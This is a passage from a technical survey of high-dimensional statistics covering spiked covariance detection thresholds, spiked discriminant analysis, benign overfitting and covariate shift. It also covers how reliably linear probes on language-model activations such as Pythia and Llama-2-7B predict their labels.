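where T(ℓ) is the average of x/(ℓ − x) over the sample eigenvalues x of the other features. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives T = 1/√γ at the upper edge of the bulk, and T falls towards zero as ℓ increases. The left side of the equation therefore rises with ℓ while the right side falls, and they can meet above the edge only if the right side is larger at the edge itself. This requires (1 + θ)(1 + √γ) > (1 + √γ)², which simplifies to

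θ > √γ

This is the detection threshold, or Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Above it, T(ℓ) = 1/θ, and

largest sample eigenvalue = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

squared cosine between the sample and true directions = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk regardless of θ, and the squared cosine tends to zero, so the leading eigenvector is no better than a random direction.

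| γ | Upper edge of the bulk | Largest eigenvalue, θ = 2 | Squared cosine, θ = 2 | Largest eigenvalue, θ = 10 | Squared cosine, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.93 | 11.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 12.1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 15.4 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0 | 24.2 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 121 | 121 | 0 | 121 | 0 |

With θ = 2 and γ = 1, the squared cosine is (1 − 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 0.5, so the learned direction is at 45° to the true one. At γ = 4, the same spike is exactly at the threshold, and the sample eigenvector recovers none of the true direction. The largest sample eigenvalue is then 9, three times the true variance along the spike, but data with no spike would give the same value.

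Reaching the threshold takes n = p/θ² examples, so halving the strength of a spike quadruples the number. For p = 8,192 and θ = 2, it takes 2,048 examples to reach the threshold and about 57,000 to reach a squared cosine of 0.9. These figures are limits for large p, and in real samples the change at the threshold is gradual. They also apply only when the leading eigenvector is used to estimate v. Labels, or knowledge that v involves only a few features, provide other ways to find the direction.

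### Variance, detectability and usefulness for the label

A direction along which the data vary a lot is not necessarily one that the sample reveals, and neither property makes it informative about the label. Sifaou, Kammoun and Alouini (2020), in *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis Classifier for Spiked Covariance Model*, use a separate quantity for each:

- the excess variance θ along the spike;
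- the squared cosine a between the sample and true directions, which depends on θ and γ;
- the share b of the squared class difference that lies along the spike, b = (v·δ)²/‖δ‖².

The labels have no influence on θ or a when Σ is the within-class covariance, and γ has no influence on b. For a single spike, the best possible SNR is

SNR = ‖δ‖ √(1 − bθ/(1 + θ))

Suppose the class means are ±μ with ‖μ‖ = 2, as before, so ‖δ‖ = 4, and let θ = 10. The best possible accuracy is 97.7% for b = 0, the same as with no spike, 93.0% for b = 0.5 and 72.7% for b = 1. A strong spike adds within-class noise along its direction, so it lowers accuracy most when the class difference lies along it. When b = 0, however, keeping only the leading principal component would discard all the information about the label.

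The spike can instead come from the class difference itself. Suppose the within-class covariance is the identity and we pool the examples, ignoring their labels. The pooled covariance is I + μμᵀ, which has a spike of strength θ = ‖μ‖² = 4 along μ, the direction that separates the class means. Principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance, can find this direction without labels if γ is below 16.

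Labels still help. At γ = 12 the difference of means is 84% accurate, against 69% for the leading principal component. At γ = 16 the difference of means still reaches 81% but the principal component is at chance. (PCA also leaves the sign of the direction open, so someone needs a few labels to decide which end is positive.)

Far from the threshold, unlabelled examples are nearly as useful as labelled ones for locating the direction. With p = 8,192, about 3,070 unlabelled examples locate it as accurately as 2,048 labelled ones. This comparison assumes that the class difference is the only spike. If there is a stronger spike unrelated to the label, the leading component will align with that spike instead.

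### Discriminant analysis with spikes

Sifaou and colleagues modify Fisher's rule to use this structure. They replace the inverse sample covariance by

I + k₁û₁û₁ᵀ + … + k_r û_r û_rᵀ

where the û's are the leading sample eigenvectors and each k is an adjustable number. A negative k reduces the weight along its direction. The true inverse covariance has k = −θ/(1 + θ) along the true spike, but this is not the best value when û is only an estimate.

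With one spike and equally common classes with means ±μ, their asymptotic accuracy becomes

accuracy = Φ( ‖μ‖G / √(D + γ/‖μ‖²) )

G = 1 + abk

D = 1 + θb + 2ab(1 + θ)k + ab(1 + θa)k²

The term γ/‖μ‖² comes from errors in the estimated means, as it did for the difference of means. Maximising the accuracy over k gives

k = −(θ(1 − b) − γ/‖μ‖²) / (1 + θa − ab(1 + θ))

For θ = 10, γ = 1, b = 0.5 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the best k is −0.94, which gives an accuracy of 88.6%. The difference of means (k = 0) reaches 78.8%, Fisher's rule 50%, and the best possible classifier 93.0%. When b is close to 1, the best k is positive, so the classifier should put more weight on the noisy direction, because the class difference lies along it and the other directions mostly add errors in the means.

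None of θ, a and b is known in advance, but one can estimate all three above the detection threshold. The largest sample eigenvalue ℓ gives θ by inverting the formula (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ):

θ̂ = ½[ ℓ + 1 − γ + √((ℓ + 1 − γ)² − 4ℓ) ] − 1

An observed eigenvalue of 4.5 at γ = 1 therefore implies θ = 2. We can calculate a from this value of θ. Dividing the share of the estimated class difference along û by a then gives b, after a correction for noise in the means. Below the threshold, ℓ no longer depends on θ, so this method cannot estimate θ.

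Sifaou and colleagues tested the spiked rule on recordings of two easily confused vowel sounds, with 256 features and up to 1,000 training examples. With 1,000 examples, its error was 17.4%, compared with 21.2% for ridge-regularised discriminant analysis and 20.1% for a linear support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the gap between the classes). A support vector machine with all its settings tuned had an error of 17.6%. On handwritten 4s and 9s, the spiked rule made over 10% fewer errors than the ridge rule. Some of the spiked rule's advantage may come from its optimised threshold and from a search for the ridge penalty that covered only a hundredfold range.

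Sifaou, Kammoun and Alouini (2020), in *High-Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Spiked Covariance Model*, let each class have its own spikes. The best boundary is curved, and the classes can be told apart even when their means are equal. The accuracy has no closed form, so they choose the k's to maximise the ratio of the gap between the classes' mean scores to the spread of the scores.

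Their main test used brain recordings with 178 features, made while patients had their eyes open or closed. With 200 training examples, the spiked quadratic rule had an error of 27.0%, compared with 33.7% for the ridge version. A support vector machine with a cubic boundary needed 2,000 examples to match the spiked rule. A linear support vector machine was hardly better than chance at any sample size, which suggests that the two classes differ mainly in their covariance and that no linear direction would separate them well.

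In both methods the spikes have fixed strength, so the noise in the estimated means never disappears in the proportional limit. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (Chen and Tang, 2021) studies spikes that can grow in proportion to p. The directions of such spikes are easy to learn because, when θ = cp, the ratio γ/θ in the cosine formula becomes 1/(cn), which does not depend on p. With c = 0.1, 90 examples give a squared cosine of about 0.9 however many features there are.

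Chen and Tang use the estimated spikes to rescale the data so that the noise is about equal in all directions. They then keep only the s coordinates with the largest class differences and apply Fisher's rule to those. They prove that the error tends to the lowest possible value if s√(ln p / n) tends to zero, which allows p to be far larger than n. This result assumes that the rescaled class difference is zero in all but a few coordinates. Without this assumption, the errors in thousands of estimated means would add up as before.

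Huang derives the accuracy of other linear classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines, when each class has its own spikes. He uses the replica method from statistical physics and checks the results by simulation. Under a heavy ridge penalty, these methods all reduce to the difference of means and perform equally well, so the choice between them matters mainly when the penalty is light.

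### When alignment with a spike makes overfitting harmless

In regression, where the label is a number, variation along a spike can cause the label to vary, so it is not merely noise. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study when a model that fits every training label exactly, including the noise, still predicts well.

Let the label be y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has length 1 and the features have one spike of strength θ along u. For γ above 1, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and Li and Sonthalia study the shortest one. In the notation used here, its expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable σ², is

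(1 − 1/γ) [ 1 + (β·u)² θ(γ² − 2γ − θ)/(θ + γ)² ] + σ²/(γ − 1)

Alignment between β and the spike reduces this error only if θ > γ(γ − 2). Below γ = 2 it always helps. At γ = 10 it helps only for θ above 80, although PCA can detect the spike from θ = 3.2. Detecting a direction is thus a much weaker condition than benefiting from it. (Li and Sonthalia place the detection threshold at (1 + √γ)², but that is the upper edge of the bulk. The threshold for the excess variance is √γ.)

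They classify overfitting by what happens to the error as γ increases further. It is benign if the error tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. For β exactly along the spike, the outcome depends on how θ grows:

- if θ stays fixed, overfitting is tempered;
- if θ grows, but more slowly than γ², overfitting is catastrophic;
- if θ grows in proportion to γ², overfitting is tempered again;
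- if θ grows faster than γ², overfitting is benign.

If β is perpendicular to the spike, overfitting is tempered in every case.

Whether a stronger spike increases the error depends on how one measures it. When β lies along the spike, the label has variance 1 + θ without noise, so a stronger spike also increases the variance the model has to predict. The table gives the errors for γ = 10 and σ = 0, calculated from the formula.

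| θ | Error, β perpendicular to spike | Error, β along spike | Variance of the label, β along spike | Share of variance unexplained, β along spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.48 | 11 | 22.5% |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 81 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1,001 | 0.01% |

For β perpendicular to the spike, the model leaves 90% of the label's variance unexplained at every θ. Alignment therefore reduces the error as a share of the variance throughout, and the "catastrophic" regime includes models that explain most of the label's variance. Absolute error is the right measure if the harm from a mistake depends on its size in fixed units.

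Li and Sonthalia also let the label depend on the spike and the background with different coefficients. Benign overfitting is then impossible if each coefficient is the same in training and testing. Alignment helps only when the ratio of the spike coefficient to the background coefficient lies in a certain range, so it may not help when the label depends very strongly on the spike. In small neural networks, they likewise found that alignment reduced the error when the spike coefficient was 1 but increased it when the coefficient was 0.1 or 10.

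For distribution shift, the important case is a spike coefficient that changes between source and target. The resulting error is proportional to the variance along the spike, so it grows without limit as the spike gets stronger, even though a strong spike makes its coefficient easy to learn on the source.

### Learning directions from unlabelled data

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-stage procedure that resembles probing a pretrained network. The first stage applies PCA to n_u unlabelled examples and keeps the leading m components. The second fits a linear regression to n_l labelled examples, using only those components as features.

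The unlabelled data have a spike of strength θ_u along v, and the labelled data have a spike of strength θ_l along q. The label is β·x plus noise of variance σ², and test examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The shift between the unlabelled and labelled data therefore affects the choice of components but not the regression.

The learned weights differ from β for three reasons.

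**Missing signal.** The regression can't learn the part of β in the discarded directions. If m exceeds n_l, it also misses part of β within the retained directions, because the labelled examples don't span all of them.

**Leaked signal.** Discarded directions can still influence the weights. The spike q usually lies partly inside and partly outside the retained subspace, which makes the retained and discarded features correlated. The regression then uses retained features as substitutes for discarded ones. Let P be the projection onto the retained components and P⊥ the projection onto the discarded ones. The leak adds A times the retained part of q to the weights, with

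A = θ_l (β·P⊥q) / (1 + θ_l ‖Pq‖²)

(If m exceeds n_l, only the part of q that the labelled examples cover enters the weights.)

**Variance.** The remaining influence of the discarded features acts like extra label noise. If it has variance s², the contribution to the squared error of the weights is

V(s² + σ²), where V = m/(n_l − m) for m < n_l, and V = n_l/(m − n_l) for m > n_l

The peak in this term is now at m = n_l instead of p = n_l. With 2,000 labelled examples, V is 0.05 for 100 components, 19 for 1,900, and 0.32 for all 8,192. A good choice of m can avoid the peak without a ridge penalty.

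Suppose, for example, that β = q, θ_l = 10, and the single retained component has a squared cosine of 0.5 with q. The leak makes the regression give this component a weight 1.83 times as large as the projection of β onto it. On the labelled distribution, the larger weight reduces the squared prediction error, excluding label noise, from 3.0 to 0.92. But if the classifier's features later lose their spike, so that the target covariance is the identity, the larger weight increases the error from 0.5 to 0.85.

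### When fewer components are better

Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes when the label depends on the spike direction:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled examples, it is best to keep all components, because PCA can't tell which ones matter.
- With many unlabelled and few labelled examples, it is best to keep a small number.
- With many labelled examples, there is little need to compress, because the regression can learn the weights on all the features.

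To approximate the boundary between the first two regimes, they compare the extremes of keeping one component and keeping all of them. The comparison is simple when v, q and β all coincide, β has length 1 and both spikes have strength θ. Let γ_u = p/n_u and γ_l = p/n_l, with γ_l above 1. Leaving out the unavoidable σ², the prediction errors are

one component: γ_u(1 + θ)/θ² (up to the detection threshold, γ_u = θ²)

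all components: γ_l(γ_l − 1)(1 + θ)/(γ_l + θ)² + σ²/(γ_l − 1)

The error for all components agrees with Li and Sonthalia's formula. The error for one component increases steadily with γ_u and reaches 1 + θ, the label's entire predictable variance, at the detection threshold.

With p = 8,192, θ = 10, σ = 1 and 2,048 labelled examples, keeping all p dimensions gives an error of 1.01, while keeping one component learned from 8,192 unlabelled examples gives 0.11. The two errors are equal at about 900 unlabelled examples. With fewer than 82, the spike is below the threshold and the single component is useless.

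More unlabelled data can't compensate for a large shift between the two stages. If β still lies along q but v points elsewhere, PCA finds v even with unlimited unlabelled data. With the numbers above, keeping one component is worse than keeping them all once the angle between v and q exceeds about 46°. An intermediate number of components may do better than either extreme, but the added components come from the bulk and carry no special information about q.

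Low label noise also favours keeping more components. Suppose the two spikes coincide, PCA has found their direction exactly, and σ² is 0.1. Then keeping one component beats keeping all of them only if at least 23% of the squared length of β lies along the spike. Now suppose there are more labelled examples than features, half of β's squared length lies along the spike, and σ = 1. Then keeping all components is best only with more than three labelled examples per feature. If β lies wholly along the spike, keeping all components is never best, however many labelled examples there are.

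Njaradi and colleagues also compare adding one unlabelled example with adding one labelled example, with m at its best value for each. Over a broad range of moderate to large n_u, the unlabelled example reduces the error more. This comparison leaves out the usual difference in cost, which would favour unlabelled data further.

### The check on language models

The researchers first replaced PCA with autoencoders, networks that compress their input to m numbers and then reconstruct it. Linear autoencoders followed the predicted boundaries closely, but non-linear ones deviated when unlabelled data were scarce, which is when autoencoders tend to memorise examples. The three regimes also remained when the eigenvalues declined gradually as a power law, although the best m was then often intermediate instead of very small.

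The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from many stages of training. Linear probes were trained to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, using the final-layer activations at the last token, projected onto the leading m principal components. The checkpoint's training step stood in for n_u.

With 2,000 labelled sentences, later checkpoints did best with fewer components, as predicted. With larger labelled sets, accuracy rose with m, and compression helped little or not at all. Adding errors to the training labels lowered the best m, which also agrees with the theory. The general pattern held on nine language-understanding datasets and in models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

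But with only about 100 labelled sentences, the best m was large again. The simplest version of the theory predicts strong compression in this case, since unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. Njaradi and colleagues attribute the result to weak alignment between sentiment and the dominant directions. Their theory allows this explanation, but they would need to measure the alignment separately to confirm it.

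The training step is also an imperfect substitute for n_u. In the theory, more unlabelled data improve the estimate of fixed directions, whereas further training changes the activations. A later checkpoint may therefore need fewer components because it represents sentiment more strongly, even if its components are estimated no better. The eigenvalues of the activations followed an approximate power law, so the test supports the qualitative pattern more than the exact thresholds. Because each probe's training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the experiment does not test whether the leading components remain a good choice when the probe is applied to a new distribution.

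## When the target covariance differs from the source covariance

Every trained classifier has errors in its weights whose size depends on the source data, but how much they affect its predictions on the target depends on the target data. In the covariate shifts considered here, the covariance of the inputs changes from Σ on the source to Σ* on the target, while the true rule stays fixed. The exact results are for regression, so we start there and then consider what they imply for classifiers.

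### The error of least squares on a shifted target

Suppose the label is y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², with the same β on source and target. The inputs have mean zero, and Σ is now the covariance of all of them. Least squares chooses the weights β̂ that minimise the total squared error on n training examples. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and ε is the vector of label noise, then

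β̂ − β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

All the error in the weights therefore comes from label noise, and its covariance matrix is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. On a new target input x, the prediction is off by (β̂ − β)·x. The average square of this is (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ*(β̂ − β), which averages over the noise to σ² tr(Σ*(XᵀX)⁻¹), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For Gaussian inputs and n above p + 1, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). The error beyond the unavoidable σ² is then

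excess error = σ² tr(Σ⁻¹Σ*) / (n − p − 1)

Tripuraneni and colleagues rewrite the trace using the source eigenvectors:

tr(Σ⁻¹Σ*) = r₁/λ₁ + r₂/λ₂ + … + r_p/λ_p

As before, λᵢ is the source variance along the i-th eigenvector, and rᵢ is the target variance along the same direction. Without a shift, every ratio rᵢ/λᵢ is 1, the trace is p, and the covariance has no effect on the error. Least squares estimates the weight on a low-variance direction with a large error variance, proportional to 1/λᵢ, but the source inputs have variance of only λᵢ along that direction, so the two factors cancel. The target inputs have variance rᵢ instead, so the factors no longer cancel when rᵢ differs from λᵢ.

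Suppose p = 1,000 and n = 3,001, so that n − p − 1 = 2,000. On the source, 900 directions have variance 1 and 100 have variance 0.01. Without a shift, the excess error is (1,000/2,000)σ² = 0.5σ². If the variance of the 100 low-variance directions rises to 1 on the target, each contributes 100 to the trace instead of 1. The trace becomes 900 + 10,000 = 10,900 and the excess error rises to about 5.5σ², even though these directions accounted for only about 0.1% of the total source variance. Reducing the excess error to 0.5σ² on this target would take 22,801 source examples.

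A shift can also reduce the excess error, but by much less. If 100 directions instead go from variance 1 to 0.01, the excess error falls only from 0.5σ² to 0.45σ².

The formula also assumes that the target inputs have mean zero. If their mean is m, the trace grows by mᵀΣ⁻¹m. The assumption that the inputs are Gaussian matters less. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* that for Gaussian inputs the unshifted limit, σ²p/(n − p), follows from classical results on sample covariance matrices. The Marchenko–Pastur law extends this limit to other input distributions. The assumption that the true rule is linear matters more, because a straight line fitted to a curve on the source can be badly wrong elsewhere, however many examples there are.

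### What carries over to classification

Least squares fitted to labels coded as +1 and −1 gives the same direction as Fisher's rule, so the same weight errors occur in classifiers. But a classifier's error rate is bounded. Suppose the correct label is the sign of the true score β·x, the target inputs are Gaussian, and the true score has variance S = βᵀΣ*β on the target. If E is the excess error, the learned score is roughly the true score plus an independent error of variance E, so the two scores have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where tan θ = √(E/S).

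In the example above, let S be 4σ² and let the true rule ignore the 100 quiet directions. The shift multiplies the excess squared error by 11, while the share of target examples given the wrong sign rises from 11% to 27%. A more extreme shift would move that share towards 50%.

Multiplying all the weights by one half changes the squared error but not the ranking of the examples, so some regression error is harmless in classification. Covariate shift can also raise the error of the best classification rule, and the trace formula leaves out this rise because it compares the learned rule with the best rule on the same target.

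Logistic regression has a result of the same form. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) bounds the excess loss on the target, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, by

tr(I_S⁻¹ I_T) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target, which measure how much an average example reveals about each weight. In linear regression they are the covariance matrices divided by σ². In logistic regression, each example counts in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is its probability of a positive label, so examples near the boundary count most. The bound assumes the logistic model is correct. It also requires many more examples than features (for one of the models treated, n must grow as a high power of p), so it doesn't cover the proportional limit, which describes most probes.

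### Why unpenalised fits load on low-variance directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression puts on each direction. They use the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, along which the training inputs are exactly uncorrelated. The total squared error then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of training example j along one such direction and yⱼ its label, both with their means subtracted. The weight w minimises

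Σⱼ (w zⱼ − yⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = (covariance with the label) / (variance + λ/n)

where both quantities are sample values. (The penalty here is added to a sum over n examples, so λ/n plays the part that λ played in Fisher's rule.)

Suppose the true rule gives no weight to a direction whose sample variance is s². Its sample covariance with the label then comes only from noise and has a typical size of sσ/√n. Without a penalty, the weight is about σ/(s√n), which grows without limit as s shrinks. With a penalty it is about

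(sσ/√n) / (s² + λ/n)

The noise in the weight goes to zero as s does and is never larger than σ/(2√λ). Setting λ/n to 0.1 makes this noise 11 times smaller for a direction of variance 0.01, but only 9% smaller for a direction of variance 1.

The penalty also shrinks true weights. The same λ removes 91% of any true weight on the direction with variance 0.01. This hardly matters on the source, because the direction contributes so little to the label. If its variance rises to 1 on the target, the missing weight matters as much as any other.

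### Unpenalised probes on Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues asked whether a network uses the direction that a probe finds. They gave 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" to Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations per layer. They then fitted probes to predict the person's birth year from the layer-8 activations at the end of the name. They scaled the birth years to have variance 1.

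To test whether the network uses a direction, they took two people born in different decades and replaced the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. If it does, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by maximising the effect of such swaps, regardless of how well that direction predicts the birth year.

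| Direction | Error on training prompts | Error after swap (squared decades) | Variance along the direction | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Reference | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares predicted the training birth years best, but swapping activations along its direction had no more effect than not swapping them. The ridge direction was nearly as effective as the reference. The ridge probe gave little weight to the leading principal component, which had a variance of 25,570, so its direction wasn't simply the one with the largest variance.

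Most of the results come from probes fitted and evaluated on the same prompts, but one check held out 20% of them. Least squares had an error of 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. With 6,400 training prompts, γ is 0.64. In theory, the ratio of training error to held-out error for least squares without a shift should then be (1 − γ)² = 0.13, which matches the observed ratio of 0.05/0.38 = 0.13.

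The experiment tested interventions, not distribution shift, and a direction that the network doesn't use could still predict the label on a new distribution. But the reported figures allow a rough estimate of how sensitive each probe is to a shift. The least-squares weight vector has a squared length of about 44, calculated from its training error and the variance along its direction, whereas the ridge vector's is at most 0.2. Suppose that a shift added a variance of 0.02 to every direction in activation space, independently of the birth year. The total added across all 4,096 dimensions would be about 82, which is small compared with the variance of 25,570 along the leading component. The least-squares probe's error would rise by about 0.9, nearly as much as the variance of the birth years, while the ridge probe's would rise by at most 0.004. Nobody has tested this on the model, and real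 shifts are unlikely to add variance so evenly.

The second experiment shows that held-out accuracy can be misleading. It used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the probes predicted the probability of each state. Emneby and colleagues could enumerate every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. Least squares still put 92% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and swaps along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. Yet when they held out some sequences, this probe was over ten times as accurate as the ridge probe. Its low-variance directions evidently had a tiny but real relation to the label, which would hold in any amount of source data.

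The language-model results come from one model and one attribute. The derivation covers regression on a continuous label, but most probes use logistic regression. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ based on the effect of the swaps, which someone fitting an ordinary probe would not know.

### Which shifts are harder

The trace formula ranks shifts for least squares, but another method could rank them differently. Tripuraneni and colleagues look for a ranking that holds more widely. They call one shift harder than another if two conditions hold:

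- the harder shift has at least as much total target variance;
- its target variances, divided by those of the easier shift, never increase as one goes from low-variance to high-variance source directions.

A shift is hard in absolute terms if it is harder than no shift at all. In that case rᵢ/λᵢ falls as λᵢ rises, so the target has relatively more variance where the source had little. For least squares, it is easy to see why this increases the error. Because rᵢ/λᵢ and λᵢ run in opposite orders, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages:

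average of r ≤ (average of r/λ) × (average of λ)

The average of r is at least the average of λ, so the average of r/λ must be at least 1.

Their standard example has one third of the source directions at variance 2 and the rest at 0.5. The target variances are proportional to λᵢ^θ, where λᵢ is the source variance in direction i, and are scaled to keep the total constant. There is no shift at θ = 1. At θ = 0, every direction has the same target variance, and the excess error of least squares is 1.5 times its value without shift. At θ = −1, it is 1.83 times that value. At θ = 2, the target variance is concentrated in the directions that the source data cover best, and the excess error is a third lower than without shift.

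This ranking requires the ratios to move in the same direction all along the spectrum, so it can't compare many pairs of shifts. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four source variances, 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, each shared by a quarter of the directions. One shift changes them to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, in that order, and another to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Least squares does worse on the second shift, where the average ratio is 4.1, than on the first, where it is 2.9. For the more flexible model they study, which shift is worse depends on the size of the model.

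### Why more random features help

Random-feature regression computes N random weighted sums of the p inputs, applies a fixed non-linear function to each, and fits a linear regression to the results. It resembles a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It is useful for theory because N can vary while p and the number of training examples, n, stay the same.

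Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the exact error in the limit where N, p and n grow in proportion. When N is above n and there is no ridge penalty, their formula has a simple dependence on N:

target error = A + B / (N/n − 1)

A and B depend on the two covariances, the noise and p/n, but not on N. The second term is the error that more random features can remove. It is infinite at N = n, where the model has just enough features to fit the training labels, and shrinks to zero as N grows. When source and target have the same total variance, B is larger for harder shifts, so extra features reduce the error more on a hard target than on the source. If B is 0.1 on the source and 0.2 on the target, this term adds 0.1 to the gap between the two errors at N = 2n but only 0.01 at N = 11n. Under this formula, the target error is a linear function of the source error as N varies.

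Larger random-feature models are therefore more robust in this setting, but for a reason specific to them. As N/n goes to infinity, with equal total variances, the model behaves exactly like linear ridge regression on the original p inputs, and the non-linear function contributes part of the penalty. Extra random features average out the randomness in the hidden layer, but they don't change A, which also depends on the shift. A linear probe has no random hidden layer, so these results don't imply that it becomes more robust when it is given more activations.

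Harder shifts increase the total error of random-feature regression if the label noise is small. For the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, this means σ² ≤ 0.36 when the inputs have an average variance of 1. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, show a case with σ² = 4 where the error rises as the shifts get easier. The theory also assumes that β is random and spread evenly over all directions, so low-variance directions matter to the true rule as much as any others. The next results mostly assume the opposite.

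### When overfitting stays harmless

The shortest weight vector that fits every training label can still predict well if the source covariance has a few high-variance directions and a very large number of low-variance ones, and if the true rule lies mainly in the high-variance directions.

Let L be the total variance of the minor directions. When these directions greatly outnumber the examples, the minor parts of the training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length of about L. Adding εᵢ/L times the minor part of example i to the weights is therefore enough to fit the noise εᵢ in its label. Summed over all n examples, this gives the weight on minor direction j, which has variance λⱼ, a noise variance of about nσ²λⱼ/L². The minor directions with the least variance therefore get the least noise in their weights, whereas in least squares with n above p they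 get the most. Together, the minor directions act as a ridge penalty of size L.

Now suppose the shift multiplies the variance of every major direction by c₁ and of every minor direction by c₂. The error due to label noise is roughly

σ² (c₁ k/n + c₂ n/R), with R = L² / (sum of λⱼ² over the minor directions)

R is an effective number of minor directions, and equals p − k if they all have the same variance. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds of this form for finite samples, assuming Σ and Σ* have the same eigenvectors.

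The table applies the formula to 500 examples and 10 major directions, with errors in units of σ². The first column of errors is for a probe with 8,192 features whose minor directions all have equal variance.

| Shift | R = 8,182 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.081 | 0.021 |
| Major variances × 10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Minor variances × 10 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| Major × 2, minor × 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
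| Major × 0.1, minor × 2 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

A tenfold rise in the variance of the minor directions is almost harmless when there are a million of them, but it is the worst shift in the table when there are about 8,000. Whether the last two shifts help or harm also depends on the number of minor directions. Adding minor directions does not protect against a shift in the major ones, where the error behaves like that of ordinary least squares with k features.

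Mallinar and colleagues tested the reversal on classification, using photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset reduced to two classes. These data break their assumptions, since the labels don't follow a linear rule and the covariances don't share eigenvectors. Blurring the test images lowered the variance in all directions and improved accuracy. Adding random noise to the images raised the minor variances and reduced accuracy. When they applied both filters, the major variances fell and the minor ones rose. The combination helped a classifier trained on 500 images and hurt one trained on 2,000, as the formula predicts, because more examples increase n/R and reduce k/n. (The paper's running text swaps the two sample sizes, but its figure caption has them in this order.)

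Three-layer neural networks trained on 200 synthetic examples responded to shifts as the linear theory predicts when each example had 2,000 inputs. With 20 inputs, both the harmful shift and the supposedly beneficial one increased the error. Making the hidden layers four times as wide changed neither result, so in these experiments the number of inputs per example mattered rather than the number of parameters.

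Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the assumption of shared eigenvectors and allow any target covariance. For ridge regression, including the limit of no penalty, they bound the noise part of the error by a constant times

σ² [ tr(Σ_k⁻¹Σ*_k)/n + (n/R)·t ]

Σ_k and Σ*_k are the source and target covariances within the major directions, so the first term is the trace formula again, restricted to k features. The factor t compares the variances of target and source in the minor directions. If all the minor source variances are equal, t is the ratio of the two totals. The source's minor variance must be spread over many directions, but the target's may be concentrated in a few.

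Their conditions for an error that shrinks as fast as 1/n are as follows:

- k stays fixed and R grows at least as fast as n²;
- the target variances in the major directions stay within a constant multiple of the source variances, and the overall minor variance does not grow much;
- the true rule has almost all its weight in the major directions;
- the ridge penalty and L together grow no faster than √n.

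These results concern squared error. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that maximum-margin classifiers can also fit noisy labels and still generalise well, under much weaker assumptions on the inputs than earlier work. This is evidence that the same mechanism operates in classifiers, but it doesn't bound their error under distribution shift.

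### When ridge regression learns slowly

Ridge regression can do badly when the target has a lot of variance in the minor directions. Tang and colleagues construct a source with k major directions of variance 1, about √n directions of variance about 1/√n, and no variance elsewhere. In the target, every direction has variance 1. The true rule uses only the major directions.

The per-direction weight shows what goes wrong. Each minor direction has s² = 1/√n, so the noise variance of its weight is (σ²s²/n)/(s² + λ/n)². There are √n such directions, each with a target variance of 1, so together they add an error of

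σ² / (1 + λ/√n)²

At λ = √n the noise term is σ²/4 for any n, although the same penalty gives an error of order 1/n on a target with no variance in the minor directions. A λ well above √n makes the noise term small, but it also shrinks the correct weights on the major directions, which adds an error of about ‖β‖²λ²/n². The total error is smallest when λ grows as n^(3/4), and is then about 2σ‖β‖/√n. Tang and colleagues prove that no choice of λ improves on the 1/√n rate. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many at a 1/n rate.

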